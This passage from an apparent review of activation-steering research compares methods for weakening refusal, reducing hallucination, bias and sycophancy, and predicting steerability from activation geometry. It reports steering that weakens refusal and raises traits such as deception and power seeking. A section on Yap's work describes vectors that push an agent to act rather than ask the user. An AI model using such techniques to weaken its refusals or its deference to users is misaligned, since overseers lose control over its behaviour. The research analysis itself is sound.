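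Results for hallucination depended heavily on the model. Steering hardly reduced invented facts in Gemma or Qwen, but in Llama, CAA and the single-layer principal component raised accuracy by roughly half. Even with steering, the models rarely answered correctly (around 11% of the time in Llama's validation runs), so the improvement is probably only a few more correct answers per hundred questions.

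These figures don't show that refusal has a simpler representation than hallucination. To refuse less, a model only has to stop doing something, but to answer a factual question correctly it must have learned the fact, which a steering vector can't easily supply.

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, found a similar divide between behavior and knowledge. Their procedure builds contrast pairs automatically from any multiple-choice test with an answer key. One version uses only the questions the model gets wrong. If the model answers that the capital of France is London, the question followed by "Paris" becomes a positive example and the question followed by "London" a negative one. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations of the positive and negative examples, as in CAA. A second version compares all the model's correct answers with all its wrong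 ones. A third leaves out the answers and compares the questions the model got right with those it got wrong.

Cui and Chen tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 18 tasks, including ten categories of BBQ, three tests of moral judgment, a test of sycophancy and TruthfulQA. The table shows the average accuracy gain across the three models, in percentage points, calculated from their results for individual tasks.

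| Contrast | Bias | Morality | Sycophancy | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes only | 10 | 5 | 32 | 19 |
| All answers | 8 | 5 | 42 | 12 |
| Whole questions | 4 | 3 | 42 | 27 |

Their headline gains are 10.1% for bias, 5.2% for morality and 34.8% for "alignment", which combines sycophancy and TruthfulQA. They credit all three to the versions built from the model's own answers, but the 34.8% figure matches only the whole-question version. The version that gave the 10.1% gain on bias raised alignment by about 25 points. The gains also vary within bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with mistakes alone added 20 points on questions about race and gender together but 3 points on questions about religion.

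On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the same procedure produced little or no improvement in two of the models. This is evidence against one version of the shared-artifact explanation. If the vectors had merely made the models better at picking the answer marked correct, these scores should have risen too. In the third model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the scores did rise by about 3 to 7 points, so part of its improvement on bias may come from a general improvement at multiple-choice tests.

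The sycophancy gains look the most impressive but are the least reliable. With the all-answers and whole-question versions, the original accuracy and the reported gain add up to more than 100% in all three models. In one model, Cui and Chen report an original accuracy of 54% and a gain of 51 points, which would make 105%. With the mistakes-only version, this happens in one of the three models. Even if the true result is close to a perfect score, the model may not have stopped tailoring its answers to the user. In one question, a liberal politician asks how much more the country needs to do to ensure equal rights. The options are "A lot" and "Nothing at all", and the key marks "Nothing at all" as correct. A model can therefore get full marks by always choosing the answer that the user would reject, which depends on the user's identity just as much as flattery does.

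### How much of the recipe stays fixed

These studies differ in how much they retune the method for each behavior. Tan and colleagues used layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen for every dataset because they found that the best layer barely changed between datasets. Cui and Chen searched for the best layer and strength for each task. They recommend a default strength of about 1, but the best strengths they found were as high as 8 for TruthfulQA and 32 for sycophancy. A strength of 32 is much more likely than a strength of 1 to damage the model's other abilities, even though the formula is the same.

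Searching for the best strength can even reverse the vector. Siu and colleagues tried every whole-number strength from −3 to 3. When they used CAA to reduce agreement with toxic statements, the best strength was 2 in Qwen 2.5 7B, −2 in Gemma and −3 in Llama. Subtracting the vector therefore worked better than adding it in two of the three models, even though the experimenters had built all three vectors the same way. If each vector had captured this kind of bias, the signs should agree. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since the search compared strengths on only 180 questions. But a search that allows either sign can find a strength that raises the score for reasons unrelated to the intended concept.

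Changing the details of a method can affect results as much as changing the behavior. Both studies use Llama 3.1 8B and BBQ. Cui and Chen's mistakes-only version raised average accuracy from about 72% to 83%, closing roughly 40% of the gap to 100%. None of the five methods that Siu and colleagues tested closed even 20% of the gap. The comparison is rough because Siu and colleagues average BBQ with ToxiGen. They also discarded any setting that noticeably changed the model's responses to ordinary instructions, a safeguard Cui and Chen did not use.

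No single method does best on every behavior, either. Siu and colleagues found that the two ablation methods generally did best on refusal and bias, while the principal-component methods showed more promise on hallucination in some models. They tentatively suggest that a difference in means suits a behavior with a sharp boundary, such as refusing or complying, whereas hallucination may not lie along a single axis. They add that their data can't separate this explanation from several others. The methods differ in their prompts, layers, token positions and directions, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

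### What else changes

A method might succeed on several behaviors by changing the model so broadly that many scores move at once. To measure this, Siu and colleagues define entanglement as the root mean square of the changes on every dataset outside the target:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Suppose four other scores change by 3, −4, 0 and 0 percentage points. The squares of these changes average 6.25, and the entanglement is the square root of that, 2.5 points. Because the changes are squared, an improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size.

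Dividing effectiveness by entanglement shows how much a method achieves per unit of unintended change. The table lists this ratio for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, in that order. A negative number means steering made the target behavior worse.

| Method | Bias | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 5.22 / 5.61 / 6.88 | −0.66 / 0.30 / 0.49 |
| Affine ablation | 2.00 / 4.19 / 2.15 | −0.96 / 0.33 / 1.20 |
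| CAA | −0.41 / 4.26 / −0.05 | 0.04 / 0.79 / 0.24 |
| Principal component, one layer | 1.77 / 2.13 / 5.31 | −0.79 / 1.76 / 0.58 |
| Principal component, several layers | 7.05 / 1.42 / 8.37 | −0.31 / 0.20 / 0.92 |

Ablation looks like a good general method for bias but a poor one for hallucination. CAA made bias slightly worse in two of the three models, although, like ablation, it takes its direction from a difference in means.

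However, the ratio makes small effects look better than they are, because its numerator is a percentage of the remaining gap while its denominator is in percentage points. For a model with 85% accuracy on a bias test, closing 10% of the gap raises accuracy by 1.5 points. If the other scores change by 2 points, the ratio is 10/2 = 5, even though the typical side effect is larger than the intended effect.

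Side effects fell mainly on moral and political judgment and on "social behaviors", which include sycophancy, favoring the developer's own products, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. Entanglement for these two groups exceeded 10 points in Llama and was about 5 in the other two models. For reasoning, it was below 2 points in all three models. In the worst case, a score for social behavior fell by 76%.

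Siu and colleagues found that weakening refusal consistently made models more sycophantic. The two behaviors may be linked, perhaps because both changes involve going along with the user, but the evidence is thin. It rests on 110 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. An earlier comparison with human raters found an average agreement of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Siu and colleagues advise readers to treat these results as indicative trends.

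Other side effects differed from model to model. Weakening refusal greatly increased agreement with toxic statements in Llama but hardly affected it in Qwen. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The largest shifts were 28% to the left and 25% to the right in the full paper, but 19% and 21% on the conference's abstract page. If two behaviors were linked by their meaning, the side effect should have the same sign in every model. These reversals fit better with accidental overlap between directions, which Siu and colleagues favor as an explanation but present only as a hypothesis.

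The strength of the steering also matters. When the experimenters removed the filter that rejected disruptive settings, steering became more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Cui and Chen's results follow the same pattern. Steering against bias usually lowered scores only slightly on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Steering against sycophancy lowered them by an average of 21 points, and by 38 in the worst combination of model and contrast. When they limited the strength to 5, the average loss for sycophancy and TruthfulQA fell to 9 points. Much of the apparent success on sycophancy therefore came from steering so strong that it made the models worse at answering questions in general.

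### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting can also change a model's behavior. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared activation steering with prompting on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. To steer each behavior, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it or were neutral, combined each with 20 questions, and computed a difference in means at layer 15. For prompting, they used a one-line instruction to adopt the persona or trait. GPT-4.1 rated the responses from 0 to 100 for how well they showed the behavior.

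| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen dispositions already present in the model but is poor at bringing in specific knowledge. Playing Marie Curie requires facts about her life and work as well as a manner of speaking, and a single vector added identically to every response may be too crude to retrieve those facts. This fits the weak results on factual questions in the other studies. The fifth type, rules of style and format, fits the distinction less well. Steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

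Steering outperformed prompting most on sycophancy, power seeking and hallucination, with a hallucination score more than 60 points higher. This doesn't necessarily mean that these behaviors are especially easy to steer. Chat models have usually been trained against inventing facts or flattering users, so prompting them to do so is a weak baseline. Bas and Novak were also trying to increase these behaviors, which may be easier than reducing them. Even if adding a vector makes a model more sycophantic, subtracting it may not make the model more candid.

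The steered text was also much worse. Its average coherence was 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 for prompting, and its relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with 78.6 or more. Both fell steadily as the steering strength increased, whereas the target behavior first rose and then declined. These averages cover all trials, so they may exaggerate the damage at a well-chosen strength. The low scores also cast doubt on some of the gains, because a judge may well give a high hallucination score to a response that no longer addresses the question. Bas and Novak found no meaningful relationship between how well a behavior responded to steering and the gap between its positive and negative examples, which they had hoped would be a predictor.

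*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest of these comparisons, with ten times as many targets. It tests 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It uses 500 concepts for most methods, with 72 contrast pairs per concept. It keeps the layer fixed and sets each method's strength once for the whole set of concepts. This is a much stricter test of method transfer than a new search for every behavior.

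GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly each response expressed the concept, from 0 to 2, and also scored fluency and relevance. To choose an intervention strength, Yang and colleagues combined the three scores so that a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. A model therefore can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question. They then measured side effects on general knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and other abilities. Unlike Siu and colleagues, they give improvements a negative side-effect score, so gains are not treated as damage.

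No method that edits activations expressed the concepts more clearly than prompting on either model without also causing greater side effects. One of the most effective, which adjusts the steering at each token, raised the expression score by 1.30 points in the larger model, but with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalized side-effect scale. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instead of English, the steered models often still expressed the concept, but their answers were less fluent and less relevant.

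Steering can therefore work on hundreds of concepts, though with tradeoffs. Yang and colleagues drew these 500 concepts from a list of features that sparse autoencoders had found in Gemma's activations, so they are not a random sample of everything a model might represent. Since sparse autoencoders look for directions, a concept gets onto the list only if some direction already appears to match it. Success on these concepts is weak evidence about how well steering works on behaviors that researchers choose because they matter to people, such as demographic bias. It is also easier to tell whether a response mentions a topic than whether a model has stopped stereotyping.

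### Bias, toxicity and sycophancy side by side

None of these studies reports results for bias, toxicity and sycophancy using the same unmodified method, so any comparison of the three must use separate papers. The table covers attempts to reduce each behavior, including two from the early experiments with Llama 2 and OPT.

| Study | Method | Bias | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Vector from one pair of prompts | Not steered | Average score down 16% in OPT and 5% in Llama 3 | Not steered |
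| Panickssery and colleagues | CAA | Not steered | Not steered | Probability of the sycophantic answer down from 0.63 to 0.56 |
| Siu and colleagues | Five methods | Less than 20% of the gap closed | Not steered | Measured only as a side effect |
| Cui and Chen | Correct answers minus the model's mistakes | Accuracy up 10 points | Not steered | Accuracy up 32 points, but one model's total exceeds 100% |

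We can't tell from these figures which of the three behaviors is easiest to steer, because they come from different models and scales, and the toxicity result uses a cruder vector than the others. The figures are consistent with the claim that adding a vector can reduce all three behaviors to some extent, which is much weaker than the claim that one fixed procedure reduces all three well.

ToxiGen doesn't fully link bias and toxicity, even though its statements are both toxic and about demographic groups. Rejecting a toxic statement shows only that a model disagrees with it, not that the model's own writing would be free of abuse. Agreement with these statements doesn't always track stereotyping on BBQ either. When Siu and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 7B only on prompts that resembled the target, reducing bias on BBQ could increase agreement with ToxiGen's toxic statements.

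## Can steering success be predicted from a behavior's geometry?

If steering works because many behaviors have their own directions in activation space, it should work better on behaviors whose contrast pairs all point the same way than on those whose pairs scatter. This could help explain the uneven results so far, and researchers could predict from the activations alone which behaviors will respond well. Two research groups have found this pattern on multiple-choice questions, but a study of free-form text looked for a similar pattern and did not find one.

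### Do the contrast pairs agree?

Contrastive activation addition averages the differences from hundreds of pairs into one steering vector, which may match the individual differences well or badly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) measures this match by averaging the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. For example, the differences (4, 3) and (2, 5) average to (3, 4), and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with that average. The differences (1, 5) and (1, −5) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.20 with it.

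Braun and colleagues tested steering on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using 36 multiple-choice datasets on personality, ethics, politics and risky goals. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering had a larger average effect and backfired on fewer questions when the pairs in a dataset gave more similar directions. Across datasets, it backfired on 3% to 50% of questions.

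In a thesis on the same experiments, Braun attributes this to individual differences cancelling when they are averaged into a steering vector. The differences had similar lengths across datasets, but the steering vectors varied in length. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be 1 divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least. Even the most steerable behaviors are therefore far from being one fixed displacement.

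Agreement doesn't show how much the two groups of activations overlap. To measure that, Braun projects every activation onto the line through the two group averages and computes the discriminability index:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the average positions of the two groups on the line, and s⁺² and s⁻² are their variances. A d′ of 3 means the averages are three standard deviations apart. This index also predicted the size of the effect and how often steering backfired.

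Even in a dataset where the groups overlapped along the steering vector, Braun trained linear classifiers that completely separated them. Perhaps the model represents such behaviors in a form that a linear classifier can detect but that adding a single vector can't change. This is weak evidence, though, because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them. In this model's 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels.

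Low agreement could mean that the model has no single direction for the behavior, or that the examples are poor. To find out which, Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions to show or avoid the behavior and some with sample answers. Vectors for the same dataset often pointed in different directions, with cosines as low as 0.07, but no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the rest, and mostly the same datasets responded well whichever kind was used. Braun concludes that the problem lies in the model's representation and that better training data can't solve it. That conclusion is too strong, because all seven kinds of prompt reuse the same questions. If a dataset's questions mix several ideas under one label, every version has the same flaw.

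The prompt experiment also shows that high agreement between pairs isn't enough for good steering. When Braun used instructions without filling in an answer, the pairs agreed so closely that a vector from 10 of them usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full set. These vectors steered no better than the others. An instruction adds similar content to every example, so the differences point in similar directions whether or not that content controls the model's answers.

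### Distance relative to spread

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extends the analysis to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of its 38 datasets, 26 cover personality and beliefs, five cover truthfulness and seven cover safety. It uses half of each dataset to build the vector and measure its geometry, and the other half to test it.

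Like Tan and colleagues, they measure steerability as the slope of the log-odds of the answer showing the behavior (the difference between the two answers' logits) against steering strength. With a slope of 1, each additional unit of strength multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise = (distance between the group averages)² / (total variance of group 1 + total variance of group 2)

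A group's total variance is the sum of the variances of its entries. For example, if the examples of a behavior are (4, 3) and (6, 5) and the counterexamples are (1, −1) and (3, 1), the averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0). They differ by (3, 4), so the squared distance between them is 25. Each entry has a variance of 1 in each group, so the total noise is 4 and the ratio is 25/4 = 6.25. If every point were twice as far from its group's average, the averages and the steering vector would stay the same, but the noise would rise to 16 and the ratio would fall to about 1.6.

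Across all the models and datasets, the correlation between this ratio and steerability was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. The table compares the ratio with the pair agreement described above, manifold capacity (higher when fewer random dimensions are enough to separate the two groups) and intrinsic dimension (roughly, how many dimensions the differences fill).

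| Measure | Correlation in each model | Controlling for layer | Controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pair agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The last two columns are partial correlations. Each observation is one dataset at one layer, so a high correlation might arise only because some layers are better than others for every behavior. Controlling for layer removes that effect, and the remaining 0.74 is the best evidence that geometry predicts which behaviors respond. Controlling for dataset instead shows whether the ratio can be used to choose a good layer for a given behavior. This correlation is also 0.74, but it falls to 0.56 when calculated from ranks, so a few extreme cases may have a large effect on it. Neighboring layers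 also have similar activations, so the study has far fewer independent observations than dataset-layer combinations.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what the ratio detects by generating artificial activations with a known target direction. Each activation was a sum of the target direction and between 20 and 120 background directions, chosen from a larger set. The target was stronger on average in the examples than in the counterexamples, while the background followed the same distribution in both. They then computed a difference in means from 400 pairs and measured its cosine with the target direction. Over 6,000 runs, this cosine had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the ratio, only −0.33 with the number of active background directions (a measure of sparsity), and about zero with the greatest overlap between directions.

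So the ratio seems to show how well the average recovers the true direction from noisy examples. But the simulation leaves out the most worrying error, which is that the two groups in real contrast pairs may differ consistently in something besides the behavior, such as the length or tone of the answers. The ratio would then be high because the examples consistently point in the wrong direction.

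### Why part of the correlation may be automatic

For weak steering, the slope is approximately g·v, where g is the readout of the behavior and v is the steering vector. Doubling the length of v therefore doubles the slope without improving its direction. Both groups add each vector at its natural length, which is the distance between the two averages. The square of that distance is also the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. Pair agreement is also related to length, because pairs that disagree cancel out and leave a shorter vector. Both measures would therefore correlate somewhat with the slope even if every behavior's direction worked equally well per unit of length.

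This can't explain everything. On the personality datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai also tried the squared distance alone. It did fairly well in the Qwen and Gemma models, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.72. In the two Llama models, the correlations were only −0.03 and 0.12, but dividing by the spread raised them to 0.70 and 0.65. Braun's result on backfires is further evidence, because making a vector longer doesn't change whether a small push moves the answer the right way. A cleaner test would give all the vectors the same length before comparing slopes.

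The slope in the formula depends on the readout g, but all these measures use only the contrast examples, so they contain no information about what the later layers do with the direction. They can predict steering only if directions that are easy to recover also tend to be ones the model uses.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests a predictor that does take the output into account. It applies the model's final word-scoring step to the activations at an earlier layer and counts how often the correct next word already ranks first. For 24 sets of simple completions, the rank correlation between this accuracy at its best layer and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. A trained probe was a poor predictor by comparison, since it could detect the answer even at early layers where steering had no effect. But these completions depend on a single word,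 and it is unclear which word to look for when predicting sycophancy.

### Why did one study find no relationship?

Bas and Novak tested whether a larger separation between positive and negative examples leads to better steering. Across their 50 behaviors, the correlation was −0.045, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.24. This rules out a correlation close to 0.76 for the quantities they compared, but those quantities differ in almost every respect from the ones in the other study.

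| | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast examples | Same question, opposite answers | Same questions, opposite instructions |
| Predictor | Squared distance divided by spread | Difference between groups, not divided by spread |
| Measure of success | Slope of the log-odds | GPT-4.1's rating of free-form text |
| Layers | Many | Layer 15 only |

Bas and Novak's predictor may not be geometric. They first describe it as the average difference in activations between positive and negative examples, but when they list their statistical tests, they describe it as the average difference in "trait expression", which elsewhere in the paper is a judge's rating of the text. If the predictor is the difference in those ratings, they tested whether prompts that bring out a behavior more strongly produce better vectors, and their result doesn't conflict with the other studies.

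The regression favors the second reading but doesn't prove it. In a simple regression, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the outcome's standard deviation divided by the predictor's. The slope here is −0.055 and the correlation is −0.045, so the standard deviation of the steering scores must be about 1.2 times the predictor's. That would be natural if both were ratings from 0 to 100, but a coincidence if the predictor were a distance between activations.

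If the predictor was a distance after all, not dividing it by spread might explain the result. Bas and Novak used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the model in which Bhattarai and Alhanai's squared distance had a correlation of −0.03. Two differences weaken the match. The rank correlation for squared distance in that model was 0.49, while Bas and Novak's was −0.12. Bhattarai and Alhanai also combined many layers, and raw distances from different layers are hard to compare because activations usually grow longer from layer to layer. A study of one layer shouldn't have that problem.

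The instructions could matter more, because Braun found that instructions make the pairs agree closely in most datasets. If Bas and Novak's instructions did the same for all 50 behaviors, the geometry would have varied too little to predict steering success.

The measures of success differ as well. Bas and Novak correlated their predictor with the final rating, not with the improvement over the unsteered model. A trait that scores 85 with or without steering would therefore count as a greater success than one that steering raises from 5 to 70. Traits that score high without steering are common. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered two models toward 53 traits and had one of the two rate all the text, including its own. The nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful, already scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering,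 and steering raised them by an average of only 2 to 4 points, while the 19 general traits, which include sycophancy, rose by an average of 21 points in the Qwen model. Log-odds, unlike ratings out of 100, have no upper limit, so raising a probability from 98% to 99.8% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

Multiple-choice questions can also miss failures in free-form text, because the log-odds of "A" against "B" can keep rising at strengths that would make the model's prose incoherent. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted steered responses into three outcomes: too little effect, success, and so much effect that the response no longer answered the prompt coherently. They tested 150 concepts in three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. As the strength increased, the success rate first rose and then fell, but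 the range of strengths that worked varied widely between concepts. Geometry might predict how far steering can shift a behavior, but not how far it can do so before the text becomes incoherent.

Fan and colleagues also show that steering success in free-form text is partly predictable. They trained a classifier to compare activations with and without steering over the first few tokens of a response. On concepts absent from its training data, it scored about 0.7 on a scale where random guessing gets at most 0.33 and perfect prediction gets 1. However, the classifier works only after a strength has been chosen and steering has begun, so this result doesn't show that the contrast pairs alone are enough to predict success.

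Finally, Bas and Novak's behaviors range from double spacing to imitating Marie Curie, and Billa found that such variety can hide a real relationship. The rank correlation between Billa's predictor and steerability was only 0.18 when the tasks differed in format and number of possible answers. It rose to at least 0.86 when every task had two answers, a consistent template and groups of similar size.

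These explanations are all hypotheses, and several could be true at once. The most direct test would be to calculate signal-to-noise ratios for Bas and Novak's 50 behaviors and correlate them with the improvement in rated text at the best coherent strength. If the correlation were still near zero, geometric predictors would probably work only for multiple-choice questions.

### What would a good predictor establish?

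If the ratio passed that test, we could reasonably say that steering works on many behaviors because each has a direction that can be recovered from examples. This would count against the idea that a vector works merely by disrupting the model, since the effect of random disruption shouldn't depend on how cleanly the examples separate.

The ratio would not show that the behaviors share a direction, because it doesn't depend on where the steering vector points. Two behaviors with the same spread have identical ratios whether their steering vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 3) or both (3, 0).

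A high ratio can't rule out a shared artifact either. Two of Bhattarai and Alhanai's safety datasets, one on offensiveness and one on unfairness and bias, contrast an option marked correct with one marked wrong, so they may not test two very different behaviors. The model might have one direction for rejecting offensive language and another for rejecting stereotypes, or a single direction for giving the approved answer. Either could produce high ratios and successful steering on both datasets. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to apply the vector from one dataset to the other.

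## Does a vector built for one behavior change another?

When each vector is tested on several behaviors, the results form a table with a row for each vector and a column for each behavior's measure. If the behaviors have separate directions, each vector should have a large effect only in the column for its own behavior. If they share a direction, each vector should have large effects across its whole row.

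A vector may also change many scores because a strong enough intervention in any direction can disrupt the model, or because some measures partly count the same thing. A convincing test therefore needs random vectors of the same length for comparison, and measures that can vary independently.

### One tendency behind five agent traits

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered five traits of an AI agent, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (roughly, boldness under uncertainty) and deference to the user. In each of 50 scenarios, the agent could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user.

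Yap built the steering vectors from sparse autoencoders rather than from differences in means. After training the autoencoders, Yap trained a probe to predict from the strengths of their learned directions whether a prompt called for a lot of the trait or a little. The steering vector was the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its weight in the probe.

The table shows the effect of each vector at a strength of 2. The numbers are Cohen's d, the change in the average score divided by the scores' standard deviation.

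| Vector | Autonomy | Deference | Tool use | Risk | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | −0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Deference | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | −0.68 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Risk | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 | −0.49 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.25 | 0.47 | −0.52 |

All five vectors raised autonomy and lowered deference, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. The persistence and deference vectors lowered the traits they were meant to raise. Yap concludes that the vectors all mainly change the same tendency, to act rather than ask.

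Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. A run scores 1 for autonomy if the model never asks the user anything, and 1 for deference if it asks at least once. The two scores always add up to 1, so any vector that changes one changes the other by the same amount in the opposite direction. Yap acknowledges this problem. A model that does nothing at all also scores 1 for autonomy. At a strength of 5, the autonomy vector stopped the model from calling any tools in any scenario, which would count as perfect autonomy. The persistence and risk vectors have the largest effects on autonomy in the table, but Yap found that they mostly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions.

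Yap's defense is that the tool-use and risk scores, which don't come from the same count, show the same pattern. The risk score is weaker evidence than it seems because it is the share of tool calls that run code or use a file-writing tool, which rises automatically when the model asks fewer questions. For example, if the model runs code once and asks three questions, removing the questions raises the score from 25% to 100%. The tool-use score is better evidence because it counts only calls other than questions. It rose clearly with the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors but not with the other two.

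Three of the vectors probably share an effect. It's unclear how much of that effect is specific to them, because all 35 steered conditions used one of the five trait vectors, with no random vector for comparison. Disruption alone seems unlikely to explain the autonomy vector's success, since that vector raised the number of tool calls other than questions from 0.30 to 2.10 per scenario. The vectors also led to different mixes of tool calls. With the autonomy vector, 48% of calls ran code and 44% searched the web, while 88% were web searches with the tool-use vector at the somewhat higher strength of 3.

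### Can perpendicular vectors have the same effect?

Although Yap's vectors had overlapping effects, they were nearly perpendicular. The largest cosine similarity between any two was 0.086. Most of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the vectors came from different layers. But the tool-use and risk vectors came from the same autoencoder at the same layer, and their cosine similarity was −0.065.

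This pair also shows that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to steering. The tool-use and risk probes accounted for almost the same share of the variation in their labels (R² = 0.792 and 0.795). At its best strength, the tool-use vector made the model take more actions (d = 0.39), but the risk vector did not do so at any strength, even though its probe could detect bolder behavior. The risk vector did make the model ask fewer questions, so Yap goes too far in calling the risk direction "causally inert", meaning that it predicts the behavior without helping to produce it.

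A test on sycophancy gives clearer evidence that dissimilar vectors can have similar effects. It uses persona vectors, which capture a character trait or a role. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed an automated way to make them, which generates two contrasting sets of responses from a description of a trait and takes the difference between the model's activations on the two sets. The sycophancy test, in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), used ready-made role vectors from a public library, none of which were made from examples of sycophancy. Each was the difference between a model's average activation when playing a role and when acting as its usual assistant self.

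The experimenters steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B toward the critical roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. For comparison, they made a CAA vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They tested the models on 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion. Because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time, they showed each question in both answer orders.

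On average, the role vectors reduced the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 68% as much as the CAA vector did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. In Gemma, the Skeptic vector lowered the share of sycophantic answers by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than the CAA vector's 8.9. The cosine similarities between the role vectors and the CAA vector were all below 0.17 in absolute value.

If a role vector worked only through the component it shares with the CAA vector, a cosine of 0.17 would give it about 17% of the CAA vector's effect at the same length. The CAA vector points toward sycophancy, so the experimenters subtracted it, but they added the role vectors. In Gemma, the role vectors' cosines with the CAA vector were zero or positive, so any shared component would have increased sycophancy. The critical roles must therefore have reduced it through some other component.

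The 98% figure for Qwen is weaker evidence of vector transfer than the Gemma result, because random vectors also reduced sycophancy in Qwen. Ten random vectors of the same length reduced it by an average of 0.76 on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 0.91. The role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average, and the CAA vector did no better against its own random comparison. In Gemma, random vectors had almost no effect, and the role vectors were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average.

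Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims, and with the Skeptic or Judge vector it stated the correct fact in all 16 cases, so it wasn't simply contradicting everything. But a role's name is a poor guide to its vector's effect. Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator did not reliably make the models more sycophantic. Adding the Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen only subtracting them did. The vectors seem to make a model disagree in several different ways rather than move it along one scale from skeptic to flatterer. The experimenters also used sycophancy questions to choose each vector's strength, so only the vectors' directions were used without tuning on sycophancy.

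Similar vectors can have different effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness have a correlation of 0.60, but steering toward nervousness changed carelessness less than nervousness.

### Do vectors for one bias reduce another?

Researchers have tested transfer between different kinds of bias, a term that sometimes covers much more than prejudice. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied four families of bias: errors of judgment, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate; choices that depend on how information is presented; demographic stereotypes, measured with BBQ; and a preference for the first option in a list. They steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, both larger than the models in most steering research.

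The vectors came from pairs of prompts with opposite guidance. For stereotypes, one prompt stated that demographic information often helps in understanding people, and the other that it doesn't reliably predict what an individual will do. An earlier design included a debiasing instruction in only one prompt of each pair. Probes trained on those pairs were more than 99% accurate, but they were detecting the instruction, not the bias.

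Subtracting a family's own vector lowered the share of biased responses by 0.14, and subtracting another family's vector lowered it by 0.13. The difference was not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors capture something common to many biases.

The control experiment suggests a simpler explanation. Random directions, and directions perpendicular to the learned ones, also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. If pushing the model in almost any direction lowers the bias score, a vector built for one bias will reduce another even if the two share no direction. The result is therefore weak evidence for a shared direction.

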